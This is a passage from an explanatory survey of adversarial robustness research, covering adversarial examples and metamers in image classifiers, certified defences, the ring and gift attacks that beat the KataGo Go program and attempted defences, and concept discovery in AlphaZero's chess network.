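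"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image shouldn't matter. Dismissing a reliable pattern just because people can't see it would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Developers still have good reason to worry about such patterns, since an attacker can fake them. The patterns also make a classifier harder to interpret, because an explanation of its decisions in familiar terms will leave out any patterns it uses that mean nothing to people.

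### Are the patterns good for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature can predict labels without being truly useful. For example, if someone stamps a meaningless mark on every training photograph of a cat, a network can learn to answer "cat" whenever the mark appears. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if networks can learn from it in several different ways.

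"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to different versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion it removes added noise. Each of the four methods was applied to robust and non-robust images made by the first of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures. A probe then tested how well the resulting activations distinguished the categories, and its accuracy was divided by the accuracy the same method achieved with normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four results was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On a harder collection with 200 categories, the worst results were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs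 trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

These results don't refute the mislabelling experiment. The fragile patterns do predict the labels of real photographs, and networks trained on labels learn them. But these patterns seem to be useful for little else, whereas an animal's shape helps with nearly any task involving pictures of animals. Whether such a pattern counts as a real feature depends partly on how "feature" is defined.

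Li and colleagues' criticism of the "robust" images is more damaging. They tested networks with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks than PGD, changing each colour value by at most 4/255. Accuracy was 12.37% for a network trained on robust images with labels, and as low as 0.23% with the other training methods. They concluded that the vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone.

### Attacks that exploit one network's blind spots

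Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples might not involve useful patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs" and propose a way to identify them. Networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, usually learn much the same patterns. An attack that alters one of these patterns should therefore affect all the networks, while an adversarial bug should affect only the network it targets.

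Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of the network under attack and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

JSΔ = D(output for the original image, output for the altered image) / average D for the two categories

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The average in the denominator is taken over pairs of ordinary images, one from each category. Suppose an attack makes the target network classify a cat as a deer. A value near 1 means that the other copies' output probabilities for the original and altered images differ about as much as they do for a cat and a deer. A value near 0 means that the alteration barely changes the other copies' outputs, so the attack has found a bug.

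Crawford and colleagues checked this measure against another sign of a real pattern. Developers commonly flip, crop, slightly rotate and recolour photographs at random during training, so that the network learns patterns that survive these changes. They applied the same kinds of changes to two sets of adversarial examples, one made by ordinary PGD and the other designed not to transfer to the extra copies. Afterwards, the network still gave 95.1% of the ordinary examples the attacker's chosen label. It gave that label to only 3.9% of the non-transferable examples, and returned 85.7% of them to their true label.

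They also repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 62.0% in the random version and 33.4% in the shifted one, which broadly confirms the original result. Networks trained on non-transferable examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve. So only some attacks use patterns that hold for real photographs.

The mixture depends on how much the attacker can change. When Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard network with a limit of 1/255, 64% of the successful examples had a JSΔ below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs apparently require smaller changes, but when the limit is large enough, PGD mostly finds the predictive patterns.

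The two weaknesses also respond differently to training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters shift slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. But it didn't make the predictive patterns any harder to alter. Altering them still took an average L2 change of 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training protected against both weaknesses.

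Crawford and colleagues expected bugs to explain why the "robust" images give so little protection, but found that the successful attacks at 8/255 mostly used predictive patterns. Their explanation is that robust features are partly built from fragile ones, so a new network can relearn the fragile parts from the same images. They add that bugs and predictive patterns probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure won't work where networks trained from different starting points differ greatly. They tested the measure on only two collections of small images.

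### Images that only the network recognises

An adversarial example looks the same to people as the original image, but the network responds to it differently. The opposite can also happen. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created images that a network treats as equivalent to a natural photograph, whatever they look like to people. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as certain mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

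To recognise a chair in dim light or from behind, a system has to ignore some differences between images. Metamers, which are different images that produce nearly the same activations in a network, show which differences it ignores. To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations that a photograph produced at a chosen stage of the network. They then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Later stages receive only what earlier ones pass on, so they also responded almost identically to both images. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and if, by three different measures, its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of photographs matched each other.

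They then briefly showed people photographs and metamers and asked them to choose each image's category from 16 options. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They easily recognised metamers matched at an early stage, which usually looked much like the original. With metamers matched at the last stages, their answers were close to guessing for all ten standard vision networks tested, and many of the images looked like noise. In a similar test with sound, listeners had to identify the middle word of a two-second clip from 793 possibilities, and they mostly failed with late-stage metamers from two speech networks.

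People might be just as peculiar, with each person's visual system ignoring differences that no one else's does. Researchers can't test this by creating metamers for a human brain, because that requires access to its internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network's design or training made its metamers much easier for people to recognise, so recognition doesn't seem to require such peculiarities.

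Other networks also had difficulty recognising the metamers, and those they did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than common to networks in general. In this respect, metamers resemble Crawford and colleagues' bugs more than the fragile patterns that networks share.

If people can't recognise a network's metamers, the network doesn't perceive as people do. Recognisable metamers are only weak evidence that it does, because a network that simply copied its input would have metamers identical to the originals. How well a network predicted brain activity, another common test, had no significant correlation with how well people recognised its metamers.

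### Texture, shape and a lesson in test design

Researchers have also studied which visible cues classifiers use. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment with "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an aeroplane filled with the texture of clocks. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard type of image classifier, mostly relied on texture. As a result, many researchers came to believe that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture.

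In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identified several problems with the test. The added texture also contained colours and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so networks that gather evidence from the whole image had more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A forced choice also measures which cue a network follows when two conflict, which may not be the cue it depends on in ordinary photographs.

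Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a written list. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that people and three networks retained. ResNet50 is a widely used convolutional design, and CLIP learned by matching images with captions.

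| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The basic ResNet50's performance dropped by far the most when local shape was lost. Modern training removed much of this weakness without changing the network's design, and CLIP came close to people on every measure. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

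This test also has weaknesses, some of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. No filter removes exactly one cue, and shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. The filters also differ in strength. Using nearly the same settings, Burgert and colleagues found that the texture filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The networks may therefore depend on texture more than the table suggests. Suppressing texture reduced the basic ResNet50's accuracy by a fifth but people's by only 2%, so the network relied on texture more than people did. Still, the evidence counts against an inherent preference for texture over shape.

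Training a network to rely less on texture doesn't necessarily make it see as people do, either. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which is known to make networks rely more on shape. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise as those of standard networks.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, which developers have also tried on Go programs, is the most successful practical defence for image classifiers. In results from January 2026, Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet50 labelled 87.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 94.1% for a standard one. When PGD altered the images with a limit of 3/255, the standard network's accuracy fell to 3.7% and the adversarially trained network's only to 83.2%. The adversarially trained network scored 61.6% at 8/255, a common benchmark, and 14.2% at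 16/255. Crawford and colleagues weren't trying to set a record, so the best specialised defences may do better, and a stronger attack than PGD might lower the figures. Still, the network only had to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, and at 8/255 it mislabelled more than a third of them after changes that hardly affect human vision.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is expected under Ilyas and colleagues' theory, since the network has to give up patterns that really do predict the label. But the network also becomes somewhat more human-like. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognisable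 metamers, so the improvement seems to come from something about the training other than the robustness itself.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, and this has happened to many proposed defences. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and gives the most common label as its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below R can alter this answer, where

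R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

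A change of this size could alter one pixel drastically or a thousand pixels by about 5 steps out of 255.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier, which, with two categories, has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. If the attacker moves the image a distance r towards the boundary, the share of noisy copies that get the original label falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, this share reaches one half when r is 0.64, and the majority can then change. Any other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well, so the guarantee holds however the network works. Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them from a large sample, which leaves a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

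On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of the images against changes of size 0.5, 37% against size 1, and 12% against size 3. Larger guarantees need more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers later obtained larger guarantees by combining smoothing with adversarial training, though others have proved limits on what smoothing can achieve. The usual form of smoothing covers only changes of limited L2 size. A slight rotation that a person would barely notice can alter so many pixels that it falls outside the guarantee.

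### Training on human judgements of similarity

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to give networks more of the structure of human concepts. People see that a dog and a fish are both animals, though they look quite different. Vision networks often group similar dog breeds well but handle these broader relations badly. In one standard network, the activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

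The researchers used a large existing set of human answers about which of three pictures is the odd one out. This set was too small to train big networks directly, so they first adjusted one network, the teacher, to imitate the answers. The teacher's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time. The most any system could reach is about 67%, because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used the teacher to pick the odd one out in a huge number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned other networks to reproduce its choices and its degree of uncertainty.

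In a new test with pictures from very different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After fine-tuning they reached 66% to 69%, slightly above the typical rate of agreement between two people. The activations for lizards moved closer to those for other animals. The networks also got better at tasks that did not involve imitating people. They improved in 32 of 40 cases when learning new categories from a single example of each, and they did better when the test pictures showed different kinds of objects from those in training, such as unfamiliar breeds.

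Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong and people find easier. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but the photographs are natural and unaltered, so the improvement doesn't show that the networks can resist a deliberate attack. It also doesn't show that they now ignore the same things as people. Among the 26 vision networks that Feather and colleagues compared, those that coped better with unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, didn't have more recognisable metamers.

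## Go programs that lose to simple tricks

Image classifiers still mislabel some ordinary photographs, so their failures under attack might only mean that they aren't good enough yet. We can test this idea with the board game Go, because the best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. A human professional may lose to another through a slight misjudgement, but she would almost never fail to notice that a beginner is about to capture half her stones.

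People also had a theoretical reason to trust Go programs. The programs learn by playing against themselves, so each version faces an opponent that takes advantage of its mistakes. An idealised form of this training provably reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### What playing strength measures

A Go program's rating reflects its average chance of winning against the opponents it has met. A gross weakness would show up in its lowest chance of winning against any possible opponent. The average can be close to 1 while the minimum is close to 0, as long as the opponents that beat the program are rare. Nobody can calculate the minimum, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

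Ratings also rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, but some researchers had argued that games like Go follow it more closely as players get stronger.

Strong play can also be further from perfect than it looks. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) mentions two programs for the board game Awari that experts had thought nearly perfect. When their moves were checked against the exact solution of the game, only 82% and 87% were correct.

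### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Given a board position, a neural network produces a probability for each plausible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries out promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, which yields a better choice than the network's first guess. KataGo plays itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the results. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

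Wang and colleagues' attacker, or adversary, had a similar design but trained differently:

- It started with random parameters and played only against a frozen copy of KataGo. Training used only the adversary's own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
- When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that trains against itself can assume that its opponent thinks as it does, but here that assumption would have been wrong.
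- It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, it got no points for an area if a few stray enemy stones remained there. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them, so the adversary's wins depended on a technicality. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early,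 and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's computing power. It won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo playing without search. They then gave KataGo 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 973 out of 1,000 against the original.

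This adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs.

### Capturing a ring

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

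The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the winning strategy. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it, which is normally a good idea but leaves KataGo's stones in a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, so the ring has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring, and KataGo has then lost too many stones to win.

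For most of a game like this, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Yet people can easily see the danger once they know to look for it, and they can teach a novice to avoid it.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These win rates are notable because the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak should never beat a superhuman program.

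People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way. So the adversary had found a general gap in how these programs judge positions, not just a sequence of moves that happened to work against one network.

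### What goes wrong inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activations were fairly similar up to the network's 25th layer. At layer 26, a few channels, each of which computes one number for every point on the board, responded very differently to the two positions. A version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the original in much the same channels. These results suggest where the fault lies, but they don't show what the channels compute or that changing them alone would fix it.

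In a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that the network estimates a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to neighbouring stone. This would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it. But when the stones form a ring, the counts could go round it and include the same liberties twice. Wu was over 70% confident that something like this was happening.

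He gave Go Magic a related example. An eye is false, and gives no protection, if the stones around it aren't securely connected. Players usually call an eye false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. But stones in a loop are also connected the long way round, so a group can survive with two eyes that are false by this rule. Human beginners make the same mistake, but they usually understand once somebody explains it.

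Wu proposed that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has few examples to learn from. Wu also proposed that KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, makes the network more likely to learn a local shortcut. Later experiments gave evidence against the second idea.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. They wanted a program that would avoid any game-losing blunder a person would avoid, take a lot of computation to attack, and use extra search efficiently to overcome any remaining weakness. They trained a new adversary against each defended program.

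Wu had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with a ring on the board, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 94.1% of its games against the original adversary even without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues then beat a network from December 2023. After Wu added positions from their attacks to the training games, Tseng's team also beat the May 2024 network.

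One of their adversaries found the gift attack, a trick that doesn't involve rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason, and then needs to capture one stone back. But that move would recreate an earlier board position, which the "superko" rule forbids. Meanwhile, the adversary rescues a group that had looked lost. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. But in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences, Wu reported that changing the superko rule made no difference to the network's predictions in these positions. He noted that the rule almost never matters in ordinary games and that the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless.

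For the second defence, the researchers alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it could cope with that adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had trained against. It still lost to the last round's adversary, which had trained against the finished program, and to a new one from outside the nine rounds. Both captured rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo couldn't reliably apply what it had learned about one variant to the next.

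The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 visits it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. An adversary trained against it did far better. So convolution can't be the whole explanation for the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore unusual positions.

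| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or transformer's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions (December 2023 network) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
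| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, but the new adversary still needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues found that training KataGo to resist any one known attack took little effort, and that most of the work was in finding new attacks to train on. They therefore hope it will help to generate varied attacks faster, or to train a program against a population of different opponents.

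### How much more search helps

Letting KataGo search for longer also reduces the weakness. In the nine-round experiment, the fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo went from 512 visits to 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the best ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The gift attack also becomes less effective, which Wu attributes to the mistake becoming clear within two or three moves, so that a modest search will find it. A ring may take far longer to capture, and until the search gets close to the capture, it relies on the same network's mistaken view of who is winning.

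Against the original KataGo, the ring attack still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be below 60% or above 80%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most purposes. The defended networks lost less often, even with fewer visits, but two of the attacks in the table still won about half their games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

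More search also makes attacks harder to train, because the adversary has to practice against a slower opponent. A low win rate for the adversary at high visit counts may therefore be partly due to limited training compute.

### KataGo since the attacks

In an undated interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the problem unsolved. A ring can be large or small, with or without eyes, and can be racing to capture one or more other groups, each with its own number of liberties. There are too many combinations to cover with examples, so he expects that some will always defeat the network. He remarked that people often grasp the idea from a few examples.

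KataGo adopted its own transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The announcement describes ordinary games, and no one appears to have published an attack on the new networks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was a smaller project, so its failure doesn't establish whether KataGo's new networks are vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

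### What a failed attack tells a tester

A club player who uses KataGo to review her games will seldom see a large ring, so the program's average strength is most of what she needs to know. The average is much less useful when somebody has a reason to make the system fail, or when it has to work with partners it didn't train with. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested the second case with a program that had learned the cooperative cooking game Overcooked by playing with copies of itself. It scored 240 with a copy, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses by a method designed to rule out mere sabotage.

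A failed attack proves much less about a program's worst case than a successful one, which proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either of its weaknesses. Simple attacks that the researchers wrote by hand also mostly failed against the patched program. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. A tester who stopped there might have declared those versions safe, but the adversary from round nine beat them all, even when they searched deeply. The earlier adversaries had apparently got stuck during training.

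Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer, but no comparable guarantee exists for a Go program against every possible opponent. A tester can still report how hard the attackers tried. If an adversary fails after training with a tenth of the victim's computing power, its training method probably needs more than that to succeed, though a better method might need far less.

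## Concepts that have no human name, in chess and in language models

KataGo missed dangers that a novice can learn to see, but similar programs also find strong moves that no human expert expects. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. If a general idea lay behind the move, people had no name for it.

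Researchers can only use a probe to look for ideas they already have in mind. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to find other ideas in a chess program and teach them to people. They have also tried inventing words for what language models learn.

### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, one of these researchers, drew the problem as two overlapping circles in a lecture that AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises. One circle, H, stands for what people represent, including their concepts and the knowledge and abilities based on them. The other, M, stands for what machines represent, and the overlap, M ∩ H, contains what both represent. Kim put move 37 in M − H, the part that only machines have. The danger to a ring of stones belonged in H − M, because people could recognise it and KataGo couldn't.

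Kim wants to enlarge the overlap by developing a shared language that would let people learn from AI, a goal she describes in her ICLR abstract, *Beyond interpretability*. She doubts that it would look like any human language, and expects different tasks to need different languages.

Most interpretability research studies concepts that people and machines share. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint that Kim co-wrote, complain that the field has tried to "shoehorn" everything a machine represents into this overlap, with limited success. One of Kim's earlier tools has to start from a human concept, as a probe does. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things, finds the direction they share in the network's activations, and tests whether the answer "zebra" depends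 on it.

The picture of the circles is a simplification. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suspect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would differ on close inspection. A surprising move also doesn't prove that there is a concept behind it. The program may have found the move by calculating further than people do, by combining familiar ideas in new ways, or by using something it has learned that people don't know. Schut and her colleagues count the last two as superhuman knowledge.

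### Looking for concepts that already have names

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, combines a neural network with a search, as KataGo does. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the network had nevertheless arrived at human ideas about the game.

They took positions from 100,000 human games and scored each one for many concepts, such as how safe the king is. Some scoring rules came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand, and the team wrote 116 more. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer of the network and at many points in its training, to see where and when the concept became readable.

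Many of the concepts did become readable. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluations from the number of pieces on each side, the implied value of each piece settled near the value given in chess books after about 128,000 of the million training steps. The balance of pieces mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later.

But the list of human concepts didn't account for everything the network computed. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the list. As AlphaZero got stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely. The team also broke the activations into components without using any labels, and could not explain most of the components from the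 later layers.

People's first moves in chess became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied as it trained. Between 1400 and 1800, human players nearly always began by advancing the pawn in front of the king. AlphaZero started out choosing all 20 legal first moves about equally often. McGrath's team measured this variety in bits, and their figures convert to a rise from about 1.3 to 3.7 equally likely moves for people and a fall from 20 to about 7 for AlphaZero.

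However, not every difference from human play is a discovery. In one famous opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two of AlphaZero's training runs ended with a preference of around 90% for one reply, and two others with a similar preference for the other, so at least some of its preferences depend on the random numbers it started with.

### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

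McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing superfluous. They assume, as in probing, that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations, but they look for these directions without human labels.

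Researchers took two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, and picked out positions where the two preferred different moves. Whatever explains the disagreement probably appeared late in training, so it is less likely to be basic.

From each position, AlphaZero's search explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line it had considered and rated as worse. Their assumption was that some concept accounts for the choice. For example, the chosen line might make the player's pieces more active at every step. If so, the activations along the chosen line should score higher in the direction of that concept. To find the direction v, they solved this problem:

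minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The dot product v · z is the sum of the activations weighted by the entries of v. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of these weights. Minimising it drives most of them to zero, so the solution uses few components.

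Suppose the layer had only three components. After one move, the activations are (4, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (5, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) meet both conditions, since 4 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2. The weights (1, 1, 0) also meet them, but their norm is 2 rather than 1, so the procedure selects the simpler (1, 0, 0) over them. The weights (0, 0, 1) fail after one move, since 2 is less than 3. As written, the problem also allows v to be all zeros, so any practical version needs a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides of each inequality.

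Many directions can separate a single pair of lines. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves, and required v to separate the chosen line from all of them. When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They left out pairs in which AlphaZero rated the two lines almost equally, because its choice might have been arbitrary.

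To check the method, the preprint first applied a simpler form of it to concepts that people had already labelled. In the layer the team later studied most, the resulting directions gave the right ordering in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. AlphaZero also solved more puzzles on a strategic theme when the team pushed its activations towards that theme. The method can still miss any concept that isn't a single direction, and it looks for only one concept per plan even though a plan may depend on several.

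### Teaching a weaker network

This search produces a large number of vectors. Some of them represent ideas that people already have, and others fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to another network:

- They looked for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes.
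- As the student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero, from partway through training. It had to understand chess but agree with the finished network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
- They trained the student on some of the prototypes, adjusting its parameters so that its move probabilities came closer to those of the finished network.
- They tested it on prototypes that it hadn't seen, counting how often the two networks preferred the same move.

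Any lessons from a stronger player might help, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. In the plotted examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps to reach by self-play. The test compared the networks' preferences without any search, so the student can't have improved by calculating further ahead.

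This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers attribute that figure to requiring the student to start with less than 20% agreement, so it is not simply the share of lessons that failed.

### Is the concept new to people?

Every club player may already know a concept that a half-trained network lacks. The researchers also couldn't judge whether a concept was new by describing it in words, because any description has to use words for existing ideas, so they chose a numerical test.

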